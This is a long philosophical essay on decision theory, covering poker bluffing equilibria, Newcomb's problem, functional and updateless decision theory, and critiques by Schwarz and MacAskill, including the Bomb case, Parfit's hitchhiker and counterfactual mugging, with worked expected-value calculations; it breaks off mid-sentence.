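Unlike cards, opponents can respond to a player's policy. In *The Endgame in Poker*, Ferguson and Ferguson solve a small game where this matters. The arithmetic for the stakes below is mine, based on their general solution.

The pot holds $100. The bettor is equally likely to have an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and only she knows which. She can check, in which case the better hand takes the pot, or bet $100. If she bets, her opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in $100.

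At equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The bettor bets all of her unbeatable hands and half of her worthless ones, and the opponent calls half of her bets. If we ignore what the players have already put into the pot, her average results are:

Betting an unbeatable hand: ½ × 100 + ½ × 200 = 150

Bluffing with a worthless hand: ½ × 100 − ½ × 100 = 0

Checking a worthless hand: 0

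The whole policy: ½ × 150 + ½ × 0 = 75

The opponent has no reason to call more or less often. Two-thirds of the bets he faces come from unbeatable hands, so in three calls he loses $100 twice and wins $200 once, on average. He breaks even, as he would by folding.

The table compares three policies for the bettor, who always bets her unbeatable hands. The first three columns of results are for opponents whose behavior is fixed. In the last column, the opponent knows her policy and makes the best response to it.

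| Worthless hands she bluffs with | He always folds | He calls half the time | He always calls | He responds to her policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 75 | 100 | 50 |
| Half | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| All | 100 | 75 | 50 | 50 |

Against a fixed opponent, local credit is enough to find the best bluffing rule. If he calls with probability c, the credit for bluffing rather than checking is 100 × (1 − 2c). The bettor should therefore bluff with every worthless hand if he calls less than half the time, and with none if he calls more than half the time. This rule gives her the highest figure in each of the first three columns.

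Northcott has a similar example, a player called Stupidus who always starts by raising the maximum and folds if anyone calls. The best reply is to call him every time, although that would be a poor strategy against an expert. Northcott adds that people who play an equilibrium strategy might even lose to Stupidus. This can happen on average with more than two players, but not in a two-player game where the players take turns in each position, because an equilibrium strategy then guarantees at least an even result.

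When the opponent responds to the policy, the bettor earns the most by bluffing with exactly half of her worthless hands. If the fraction she bluffs with, q, is at most one half, he does best by folding, and she averages 50 + 50q dollars. If q is higher, he does best by calling, and she averages 100 − 50q dollars. At one half she averages $75, which is $25 more than she gets by never bluffing.

The bluffs earn the $25 indirectly, by raising the profit on the unbeatable hands. Those hands bring in $150 on average when the opponent calls half the time, but only $100 when he always folds. Billings and Kan likewise point out that, in poker generally, bluffs neither gain nor lose against an equilibrium strategy, and that their benefit appears as a higher profit on strong hands. The local credits for all the bluffs therefore add up to zero and leave out the $25 a hand. A bettor who went by those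 credits might see no harm in giving up bluffing, and she would lose nothing until her opponent noticed and began to fold every time.

A causal theorist can reply that in repeated play, the opponent learns how a player bets by watching her. A bluff today may get her strong hands called tomorrow. This is an ordinary later effect of the decision, so it belongs in the decision's causal credit along with the chips won or lost on the hand. Billings and Kan say much the same of Betty, whose raise with a weak hand looks like a mistake in isolation but might earn some compensation in future games. On this reply, the sum came to zero only because we stopped counting at the end of the hand. I think the reply is correct for almost all the poker that people play.

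It doesn't work if there is only one hand. Suppose the opponent already knows how often the bettor bluffs, perhaps from records of her play or, if she is a program, from her code. He has chosen his response before she acts, and they will never play each other again. Local credit still counts against both poor policies. If he expects her never to bluff, he will fold, so a bluff gains her $100. If he expects her always to bluff, he will call, so she saves $100 by checking. But if he expects the best policy and calls half the time, bluffing and checking have equal credit. She then has no causal reason to bluff with half of her worthless hands rather than none. The extra $25 comes from his expectation, which her decision on this hand doesn't cause, just as one-boxing doesn't cause the million.

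### Keeping a low card secret

A bluff at equilibrium costs nothing on average, so a causal theorist can follow the best policy without choosing the worse act. Garrabrant's *Counterfactual Mugging Poker Game* describes a game in which she can't. Player A receives a card that is High or Low with equal probability and may show it to player B. B then states a probability p that the card is High. A loses p² dollars whatever the card is. B loses p² dollars if it is Low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is High, so B does best by stating his true probability. They play once, in separate rooms, and B is very good at reasoning about A.

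A sees that her card is Low. If she shows it, B says 0 and she loses nothing. If she hides it and B says ½, she loses 25 cents. Showing a Low card never loses her more than hiding it, whatever number B would give for a hidden card, so under the locally causal criterion she should show it.

Now suppose B knows that A is the kind of player who shows Low cards. When she hides a card he can tell that it is High, so he says 1 and she loses a dollar. Before the deal, this policy has an average cost of 50 cents:

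Show Low cards: ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.50

Never show a card: ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.25

Showing only some of her Low cards doesn't help A. If she shows a fraction s of them and no High ones, B gives a hidden card a probability of 1/(2 − s) of being High, and A's average loss is 1/(2(2 − s)) dollars. This is lowest when s is zero, so by the policy-level criterion she should hide every card, even when she holds a Low card and could easily avoid losing 25 cents.

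If A and B played many times, a causal theorist could again appeal to later effects, because each Low card A showed would teach B to treat hidden cards as High. In a single game, B has no chance to learn this. A policy of hiding Low cards helps A only if she is dealt a High one, and she can see that she wasn't. For this reason, LessWrong's wiki lists the game as a variant of counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor asks an agent to pay because of what he would have given her if a coin had landed the other way.

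Garrabrant likes this version because the predictor does so little. In the usual story, an agent might suspect a trick and not take the set-up seriously. Here A creates the problem herself by trying to be able to keep secrets. He suggests remembering the game when tempted to say that only people with an important secret would "Glomarize" (refuse to confirm or deny something). If A refuses only when her card is High, B can infer the card from her refusal.

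## Why credit the decision procedure instead?

In Garrabrant's card game, player A loses money by hiding a Low card but benefits from being the kind of player who hides Low cards. Greene argues that a causal theorist can take account of such benefits by varying the agent's decision theory instead of her act.

He compares decision theory to drug research, in which a pharmacist varies one thing and measures its effects. Newcomb's problem allows two experiments of this kind:

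- **Vary the act.** The experiment starts when the agent can act. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so the experimenter holds their contents fixed. Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead.
- **Vary the decision theory.** The experiment starts when the agent can adopt a theory, which we assume is before the forecast. Some agents get a theory that recommends one-boxing and others get one that recommends two-boxing. An accurate predictor then examines them all, and the one-boxing theory comes out far ahead.

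Both experiments measure causal effects, since an agent's theory influences the forecast and the forecast determines what goes into the box. So Greene thinks one-boxers don't need evidential expected utility. They can disagree with two-boxers about what to vary.

He varies the theory because he thinks rationality shouldn't be a handicap. Weakness, false beliefs and bad luck can all keep an agent from her goals, but it would be odd if her rationality did too. If agents have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, the ones who tend to do best are plausibly the most rational. A two-boxer can accept the results of both experiments but still deny that the one on theories shows what she should do once the boxes are full.

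Greene also has to explain how to experiment on an uncertain agent. In Nozick's original story, we are told only that she has enormous confidence in the predictor. Her confidence might be misplaced, so we can't infer who gets rich. Greene therefore uses an "experimental resolution", an imagined situation in which the agent's beliefs are accurate. We list her relevant probabilities and causal beliefs, stipulate that the real chances match them, and work out the average result of each act or theory. If she is 99% confident in the forecast, the predictor in the resolution is right 99% of the time. Greene points out that people who say one-boxers get rich already rely on something like this.

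The method gives a different answer in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding death from cancer is worth $1,000,000. The cancer develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it. Standard EDT advises against smoking because smoking is evidence of the lesion. Greene argues that neither the act nor the theory affects the lesion, so a theory that forbids smoking costs its followers $1,000 without preventing any cancer deaths. He therefore recommends both one-boxing and smoking, a combination that neither CDT nor standard EDT allows.

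Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the same difference with a CDT agent who can make binding commitments. Before the predictor examines her, she commits to one-boxing because this makes the million much more likely. Before any cancer spreads, she can also commit to not smoking, but she declines because this would do nothing for her health.

### What each policy is worth

Let p be the predictor's accuracy, and suppose that if we changed the agent's policy, the forecast would match the new policy with the same probability. The expected values are:

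One-boxing policy: p × 1,000,000

Two-boxing policy: p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

They are equal when 2,000,000p = 1,001,000, which gives p = 0.5005.

| Accuracy | One-boxing policy | Two-boxing policy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 50.05% | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| 60% | 600,000 | 401,000 |
| 90% | 900,000 | 101,000 |
| 99% | 990,000 | 11,000 |

A CDT agent facing a 99% accurate predictor should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 to commit to one-boxing, if she can do so before the forecast. One-boxing is the better policy when the predictor's accuracy exceeds ½ + s/(2L), where L is the large prize and s is the small one. If the clear box held $100,000 instead of $1,000, that threshold would be 55%.

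These formulas match the ones for EDT, but in EDT p is the probability of a correct forecast given the agent's act, while here it is the probability that the forecast would be correct whichever policy we gave the agent. Sjölander's predictor who goes by age, sex and education might have an excellent record, but giving the agent a new policy wouldn't change the forecast, so the policy-level criterion favors two-boxing against that predictor.

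### Fixing the output of a procedure

Greene accepts a limit on his argument. If the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, no theory the agent adopts can influence it. An experiment that varied the forecast anyway would measure the effects of whatever produced the agent, and Greene doesn't count that as a test of the agent's rationality. The same problem applies to someone who first hears of one-boxing the day after the forecast, because becoming a one-boxer then can't change what is in the box.

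Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, from 2010, and the later functional decision theory (FDT) avoid this limit by relying on logical dependence. We can add a node to the causal diagram of Newcomb's problem for the output of the agent's decision procedure, meaning the answer the procedure gives when this problem is its input. One arrow runs from the output to her act. Another runs to the forecast, because the predictor has an accurate model of the procedure. CDT sets the act and cuts its connection to everything earlier. FDT sets the output and lets both the act and the forecast change with it:

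FDT expected utility of output a = Σ P(S if the procedure outputs a) × U(a and S)

Against a 99% accurate predictor, this gives the same values as those for the two policies. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion doesn't model anybody's reasoning, so no arrow runs from the output to the lesion, and the FDT agent smokes.

A procedure's output, like the sum of two numbers, has no date. So FDT recommends one-boxing even if a predictor worked out the agent's answer a century before her birth, while Greene's causal experiment gives her no reason to one-box. Greene suggests that FDT might solve the timing problems of theories like his, though he wants experiments to decide whether it does. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) also defend FDT with a new case in which they think the best act is one that CDT rejects as dominated.

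The approaches differ in what they hold fixed:

| Approach | What it varies | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | The act | Everything the act doesn't cause, including the forecast |
| Greene's causal experiment on theories | The theory the agent adopts | Everything that adopting it doesn't cause, including any earlier forecast |
| FDT | The output of the procedure | Everything that doesn't depend on the output, including a forecast based only on age or nationality |
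| EDT | The act, treated as evidence | Only facts whose probability is the same whatever the act |

Logical dependence also explains Robert_Unwin's claim that a one-boxer's type determines her utility without causing it. Suppose the agent is a program and the predictor never errs. The program outputs "one-box" when given this problem, and the predictor fills the opaque box if and only if it does. It follows that the agent gets $1,000,000. The fact about the program's output is like a theorem, which isn't an event and so can't cause anything. A physical copy of the program can be a cause, for example when the predictor scans it. So Robert_Unwin's claim is correct for a type that is a formal system, but not for PhilosophyStudent's example of a brain state. If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, the deduction fails, and the program determines only the agent's expected utility.

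The drawback is that FDT can require an agent to suppose something mathematically impossible. If her procedure in fact outputs "one-box", it could no more output "two-box" than 6288 + 1048 could equal something other than 7336, yet she has to suppose that it does in order to rate two-boxing. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that mathematicians let anything follow from a contradiction. By their standards, if the procedure output "two-box", the opaque box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't suppose instead that she is the kind of person who two-boxes, which is at least possible. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no full account of these suppositions.

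In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It might be running a different procedure, which computes the negative of each sum, or it might be running the same procedure as ours, with its makers using the minus sign to mean "positive".

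*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) drops the question. Its agent starts from CDT and looks for a correspondence between her own decisions and some process in the world. She tests it by ordinary means, such as inspecting code or searching for inputs on which the two processes give different outputs. The foreign calculator passes because we can translate its outputs into ours. She then weights the correspondence by the probability that it is real and acts on it only if doing so beats CDT's choice. Suppose she otherwise expects an empty box and gives probability r to a perfect match with the predictor's simulation. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000r to her and two-boxing is worth 1,000 by CDT, so she one-boxes if r is above one in a thousand.

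This version still two-boxes against a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. MacAskill counts that kind of result against FDT, because the appeal of one-boxing doesn't seem to depend on how the predictor works. But the policy-level criterion recommends two-boxing here, because changing the agent's policy wouldn't change their nationality, and so wouldn't change the prediction.

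### The Bomb case

MacAskill's best-known objection concerns an agent who can see that following the best policy will kill her. She must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, but left the box empty if it took Left. The predictor, who errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions, left a note saying that she had predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

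CDT and EDT tell her to pay the $100. FDT tells her to take Left, because if her procedure outputs "Left", the simulation almost certainly did too, and then there is no bomb. If B is the dollar equivalent of burning to death, the losses are:

| | Take Left | Take Right |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss before the prediction | B ÷ 10²⁴ | About 100 |
| Loss once the bomb is in the box | B | 100 |

The top row favors Left as long as B is less than 10²⁶ dollars. If an agent considers burning worse than losing that much, it should take Right under FDT too, but for any finite B, a sufficiently accurate predictor would reverse that advice.

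MacAskill holds the bomb fixed and uses the bottom row. Under his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who is certain of her situation and of what each act will bring should choose the act with the highest utility. He thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy this principle, but FDT violates it.

In a reply to MacAskill's post, Abram Demski keeps the problem's original odds fixed. At those odds, someone who takes Left almost never meets a bomb. Demski compares the agent to a gambler who accepts a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favor, loses, and complains that the bet was foolish. He also thinks that anyone who poses a decision problem should have in mind a reliable way of getting agents into it and judge them by how they do under that process as a whole.

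MacAskill objected that judging by earlier beliefs gives silly advice: someone who once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since found that she prefers hummus, would have to order avocado. Demski answers that the best policy by her earlier beliefs was to order whichever she turned out to like, so she should order hummus. His criterion lets an agent use what she learns, but it rates each response by the probabilities she assigned before learning it.

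The gambling comparison leaves out the important fact that the agent can still take Right, whereas a gambler can't withdraw her stake after the dice have landed. A defender can answer that nobody would offer such good odds to a gambler who could back out. That explains why being unable to back out is an advantage, but MacAskill can agree and still ask why an agent who can back out shouldn't do so.

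Another commenter noticed that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb, it could safely take Left, and the real agent could take Right on seeing a bomb without making the forecast less accurate. There would then be nothing to argue about. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) closes this gap by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb.

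That essay also makes FDT's advice less puzzling by treating it as a theory of commitment. Everyone agrees that binding oneself in advance can be useful, so the essay proposes a general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. On this reading, an agent who takes Left is keeping that earlier commitment, and a defender of FDT needn't call the act itself rational. Schwarz credits the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with the similar, earlier suggestion that we should become people who one-box, even if we never expect to meet a predictor.

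A commitment made today can influence later predictions, but it can't influence a prediction made by someone who died before the agent was born. In a version of Bomb with such a predictor, Greene's causal experiment doesn't support taking Left, so the commitment has to be justified by logical dependence instead.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* compares the predictor to an extortionist who encrypts a company's data only if he expects the company to pay $100 to get it back. He rarely attacks companies that would refuse to pay, but when he misjudges one, it loses its data. The extortionist has a motive that MacAskill's predictor lacks, since he bears costs whenever a victim refuses, but this motive only explains why he leaves such companies alone. The essay concludes that critics judge the bad branch while defenders judge the policy, and that the word "rational" doesn't settle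 which is correct.

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues more firmly that if the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure, one-boxing must be the answer to Newcomb's problem. But MacAskill could accept this dependence and still say that the agent in Bomb should avoid the bomb she can see.

### Schwarz's counterexamples

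Schwarz has a less deadly case with the same structure. A blackmailer who is very good at predicting people demands $1 from an agent and threatens to reveal a secret that would ruin her if she doesn't pay. She knows she will never be in a similar position again. Under FDT, she should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since she is already being blackmailed, though he admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

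A commenter called James replied in 2022 that FDT pays a small enough demand if the blackmailer is fallible. Suppose the demand is $1, ruin costs $100,000, people who would pay always get blackmailed, and people who would refuse get blackmailed by mistake with probability e. Being someone who pays costs $1, and being someone who refuses costs an average of $100,000 times e, so FDT refuses only if e is below one in 100,000. Schwarz answered that he needs only one case in which FDT refuses, and a sufficiently reliable blackmailer provides it.

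He also questions whether FDT is the only way to get the benefits of refusing. A CDT agent who would rather ruin both parties than give in will refuse as well, and blackmailers will learn to avoid her. The same goes for his version of the twins' dilemma, in which two clones under arrest each choose whether to confess:

| | The other stays silent | The other confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 1 year each | 10 years for her, none for the other |
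| Confess | None for her, 10 years for the other | 5 years each |

If each clone cares as much about the other's sentence as about her own, silence never makes their combined sentence longer and sometimes makes it shorter, so CDT agents can stay silent. James objected that this changes the agents' goals to make up for a bad strategy. That objection is fair if we are comparing decision theories, which are supposed to serve whatever goals an agent has. It matters less to someone designing an agent, who can choose both its goals and its decision theory.

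Schwarz's Procreation case raises a different problem. A man knows that having a child would make him miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose he values a good life at 100, a miserable one at 90 and never existing at 0. Suppose also that if FDT recommended against having children, there is a probability q that he would never have been born. Under FDT, refusing is worth 100(1 − q) and having the child is worth 90. If q is above 0.1, FDT recommends having the child, which would make him miserable, even though he already exists.

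One commenter objected that a line of FDT followers would need a first ancestor with no such reason to have children. Another said the comparison with CDT is unequal because only the FDT follower's existence is at stake in his choice. Schwarz answered the charge of paradox by saying that the man merely has reason to believe his father faced the same choice, which involves no contradiction.

The case is a stronger objection to FDT than to the policy-level criterion in general, because the man's own policy had no influence on his father. If we suppose only that the man is the kind of person who refuses, as Schwarz would prefer, his father's choice stays fixed and the man should refuse. FDT gives the opposite advice because it also varies the choices of everyone else who follows FDT.

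Schwarz filled in the details of a clearer case suggested by a commenter called D. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20. On Friday, she asks him to give back $9. She convinces him that before paying him, she worked out that FDT would advise him to return the $9, and that this amused her so much that she paid him $20 instead of the $10 she would otherwise have paid. According to FDT, returning the money leaves Fred with $11 and keeping it leaves him with $10, so he should return it, even though he has the $20 in his wallet.

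Alice's payment depends on what FDT advises, not on whether Fred follows it. If Fred is a CDT agent, she still pays him $20, and he keeps all of it. D argued that this makes her treatment of him fair by any normal definition. If FDT advised keeping the money, she would pay Fred $10 whichever theory he followed. FDT's actual advice therefore leaves an FDT follower $1 better off and a CDT agent $10 better off.

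## What do Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging add?

Robert_Unwin's second argument against rating single decisions was that a "local Markovian criterion" is inadequate for winning. In probability theory, a process is Markovian if its next step depends only on its present state. An agent who chooses by such a criterion picks the act that will cause the most utility from her present situation and ignores what she did or promised earlier. This does no harm at a roulette wheel, because earlier spins don't affect the next one.

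Under the criterion, an agent ignores only the promises and resolutions that she can now drop without penalty. If she has signed a contract with a $2,000 penalty for breaking it, she counts the penalty because it is part of her present situation. In Parfit's hitchhiker, she can die because she would ignore her promise to pay the driver.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The problem comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, and Yudkowsky and Soares added the figures. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him. He can't make her pay once they arrive, but he can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. Being left to die would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

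Let q be the driver's accuracy, and let death count as zero. An agent who would pay gets the ride with probability q, and an agent who wouldn't pay gets it with probability 1 − q:

Policy of paying: q × (1,000,000 − 1,000) = 999,000q

Policy of refusing: (1 − q) × 1,000,000

Paying is the better policy when q is above 1,000,000 ÷ 1,999,000, or about 0.50025. That is slightly lower than the 0.5005 threshold in Newcomb's problem, because a payer whom the driver misjudges keeps her $1,000. At 99% accuracy, paying is worth 989,010 and refusing is worth 10,000.

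Once the agent is in town, q no longer matters. She has 999,000 if she pays and 1,000,000 if she doesn't, so paying causes a loss of 1,000 and she should keep the money under CDT. She should also keep it under EDT, because she already knows that the driver rescued her, so paying is no longer evidence of a rescue. An agent who can foresee this in the desert can't honestly say that she will pay, and the driver leaves her there.

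The driver has to be good at predicting whether the agent will pay, which is not quite the same as detecting lies. An agent who sincerely but wrongly believed she would pay could pass a test for lying, get the ride and then keep the money. The calculation therefore assumes that agents know what they will do when they arrive.

A causal theorist can easily explain why the agent would want to bind herself. If she could sign the contract with the $2,000 penalty in front of the driver, her signature would help cause the rescue. Signing would raise her expected utility from 10,000 to 989,010, so CDT recommends it. In town, paying the $1,000 would then be cheaper than paying the penalty, so CDT would also recommend paying the $1,000.

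Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, considers a stronger kind of binding, in which the agent turns her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan. He argues that such an agent doesn't decide anything when the time comes, since she made her only decision earlier. If the hitchhiker binds herself this way, her promise can get credit for the rescue under the locally causal criterion, and she makes no decision in town that could be rated.

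The dispute is about an agent who reaches town and is still free to keep the money. Parfit held that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally, so she could want to be someone who pays and still regard the payment as a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if one were bound, and an agent who can do that doesn't need an enforceable contract.

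### When both boxes are clear

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the hitchhiker with a version of Newcomb's problem, which they credit to Gary Drescher, where both boxes are transparent. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the second box if she expected that the agent, on seeing it there, would leave the $1,000 in the first box. The agent sees the million.

They call this problem precisely equivalent to the hitchhiker. The arithmetic supports them, provided that the agent takes the $1,000 whenever the other box is empty. For a predictor with accuracy q, the two policies are worth:

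Leave the $1,000 if the million is there: 999,000q + 1,000

Take both boxes if the million is there: (1 − q) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Each figure is exactly $1,000 higher than in the desert, so the threshold for q is the same. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is because the money in the box is vivid, while refusing to pay the driver means betraying someone who saved your life.

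CDT and EDT agents take both boxes, since an agent who has seen the million learns nothing more about it from her choice. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows this in a diagram, where seeing the prediction blocks the path that made one-boxing evidence of the million.

As Wells also found, an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT, since a rational agent shouldn't expect information to make her worse off. An FDT agent doesn't need a blindfold because she acts as she would have committed herself to act, whatever she sees.

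Many people who favour one-boxing seem to have commitment in mind rather than evidence. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers followed EDT. Many argued that committing to one-boxing makes it likely that the predictor will put the million in, and they agreed, after some discussion, that this reasoning also supports leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are transparent.

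In the transparent version with a perfect predictor, an agent who sees the million will leave the $1,000, so there seems to be no question left about what she should do. The essay *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* proposes asking the question from an imagined state of knowledge, with some of her information erased. If the predictor is only 99% accurate, the question makes sense without erasing anything, because some agents who see the million do take both boxes.

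### Counterfactual mugging

In Parfit's hitchhiker and the Newcomb problem with transparent boxes, the agent who accepts a loss has at least received the larger benefit. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) describes a case in which she has received nothing. Omega, an honest and extremely good predictor, tells an agent that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay on tails.

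| | Would pay on tails | Would refuse on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Coin lands heads | 10,000 | 0 |
| Coin lands tails | −100 | 0 |
| Average before the toss | 4,950 | 0 |

The paying policy can be better even if Omega's predictions are sometimes wrong. If they are right with probability r, the paying policy is worth 5,000r − 50 and the refusing policy is worth 5,000(1 − r), so paying is better when r is above 0.505. At 99% accuracy, paying is worth 4,900 and refusing is worth 50.

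Once the coin has landed tails, only the tails row of the table applies. The agent loses $100 if she pays and nothing if she refuses, so she should refuse according to both CDT and EDT.

Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. The agent will never meet Omega again, so she can't be protecting a reputation. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so she can't be paying for the sake of other selves in parallel worlds where it landed heads. Nor can she commit to paying in advance, because she first hears of the game when Omega tells her the result. If she had known earlier, she could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 unless she paid Omega, and a CDT agent would have done so.

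One-boxers can point to their millions, and hitchhikers who pay can point to their survival. In counterfactual mugging, though, people with the better policy are permanently $100 poorer after tails than those who refuse. The case for paying depends entirely on averaging over both results of a coin toss, even though the agent already knows how it landed. If refusing is a mistake, "ignoring earlier commitments" doesn't describe it, because the agent who refuses never made a commitment. She ignores how her choice on tails would have affected her on heads.

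### Two changes to causal decision theory

These cases combine two ways of departing from CDT. One is to count non-causal dependence, such as the link between an agent's choice and her twin's. The other, which theorists call "updateless" choice, is to follow the policy that looked best before the agent received her present information. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes this as the first of two ideas behind the updateless decision theory (UDT) that Wei Dai proposed in 2009.

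An agent can make either change without the other. EDT counts non-causal dependence but uses everything the agent now knows. A different agent might count only causes, but follow the policy that she would have bound herself to at some earlier time. The two agents behave as follows, if the predictors are accurate:

| Problem | Counts evidence, uses present beliefs | Counts only causes, uses earlier beliefs |
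|---|---|---|
| Twins' dilemma | Cooperates | Defects, unless her earlier choice could have influenced both twins |
| Newcomb's problem | One-boxes | One-boxes, if her earlier choice could have influenced the forecast |
| Transparent Newcomb | Takes both boxes | Leaves the $1,000, on the same condition |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Refuses | Pays |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuses | Pays, if her earlier choice could have influenced Omega's prediction |

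So to win in the hitchhiker, the clear boxes and the mugging, an agent has to choose using its earlier beliefs, and counting evidence isn't enough. In the twins' dilemma, it has to consider non-causal dependence if the twins are already separate and alike. Either approach solves Newcomb's problem, so it is a poor guide to the difference between the two.

The right-hand column also shows when a binding promise would satisfy a causal theorist. The hitchhiker can make one in the desert, before the driver decides. In both versions of Newcomb's problem, the agent must make the promise before the predictor examines her. In the mugging, she must make it before she learns the result and before Omega predicts what she would do.

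Sometimes an agent can't make a promise early enough to affect the prediction. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) mentions a predictor who relies on the agent's DNA at birth. As with a forecast made before she was born, one-boxing then needs some non-causal dependence.

FDT makes both changes. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that a CDT agent in town updates her beliefs to include being there, and then compares the effects of her acts. An FDT agent treats being in town as an input to her decision procedure, and asks what would follow if the procedure output "pay" on that input. She doesn't take the rescue for granted in this calculation, so paying is worth 989,010 to her even when she is already at the cash machine.

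An updateless agent need not count dependence the way FDT does. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that she should use conditional probabilities, much as EDT does, rather than suppose that she intervenes on her procedure's output. Its reason is that two realistic agents, whose procedures are similar but not identical, reliably cooperate only if they use conditional probabilities.

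Cooper and colleagues explore a way to reach the best policy while keeping CDT. Suppose the predictor works by simulating the agent, who can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation. If she gives each a probability of one half, one-boxing has a causal advantage of:

½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = 499,500

The same reasoning applies to the mugging. If Omega simulates the agent on heads to find out what she would do on tails, she might be that simulation. If she is, paying would cause the real agent to receive $10,000. The causal value of paying is therefore ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950, the same as before the toss.

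This argument works only if the simulated agent cares about the real one's money and Omega tells the simulation that the coin landed tails when it landed heads, even though Omega is known for its honesty. Cooper and colleagues extend the approach to cases without literal simulations. But they find that if a small change in the agent's policy can change other people's behaviour abruptly, there are some problems where no reasonable beliefs about who she is will always allow CDT to follow the best policy.

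### Paying for a benefit that never comes

The obvious objection to the updateless agent is that she pays $100 for a prize she knows she will never receive. The coin has already landed tails, so she isn't taking a risk.

One of Nesov's commenters answered with another story, in which Omega says it would have given you $10,000, but it simulated asking you for $100 and you refused. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. Before the coin toss, both stories are equally likely, so you should want to be that sort of person, which means paying when Omega asks. Another commenter replied that the stories are no longer equally likely once the coin has landed. The first commenter's argument gives a reason to have been a payer, but turning that into a reason to pay now takes a further step.

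A second story from the same discussion seems to make paying more natural. A lottery has two $100 tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Most people would probably pay him. But Bob is a friend who may do you other favours, and if the ticket had won, he might have given you the prize without checking whether you would have repaid him for a losing one. If either of these explains why we would pay Bob, the story doesn't support paying Omega.

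A symmetric version of the mugging gives the updateless side a better argument, because the agent who pays actually receives the money. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other result. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 for certain, and someone who always refuses gets nothing.

However, the two requests are so alike that paying after heads is good evidence that she would have paid after tails. An agent who counts such evidence can pay without ignoring the result of the toss. We could remove this reason to pay by making the requests so different that her answer to one is little evidence of her answer to the other, but the case then loses much of its appeal. In the original mugging, an updateless theorist must say that a policy can be worth following because of what it would have earned, and a causal theorist can consistently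 deny this.

Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, traces the disagreement to which problems count as fair. Under an updateless theory, a problem can be fair if the payoff depends on what the agent would do given any information, whereas under a theory that updates, the payoff may depend only on what she does given the information she actually gets. In counterfactual mugging, if the coin lands heads, Omega pays her for how she would have answered a request that it never makes.

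### Which earlier beliefs?

Even someone who accepts updateless choice needs to know which earlier beliefs to use. The $4,950 is the expected gain from paying for an agent who knows Omega's rules but not how the coin landed. Nesov's agent was never in that state, because she learned both facts at once. We have to construct it by supposing that she still knows the rules but has forgotten the result of the toss.

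Whether an updateless agent should pay can depend on which earlier beliefs she uses. If her earlier probability of tails was t, paying has an expected value of 10,000(1 − t) − 100t, which is positive when t is below about 0.99. She should therefore pay if the coin is fair, since t is then one half. But suppose Omega uses a distant digit of pi and asks for the money if the digit is odd. Someone who hasn't worked out the digit might also start at one half, and so should pay, while someone who knew from the start that it was odd should refuse. An updateless agent therefore has to decide how much arithmetic to assume her earlier self knew.

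She also has to decide which predictors she might have met. One commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega and nothing to people who would have paid. If the agent expects to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, the policies are worth:

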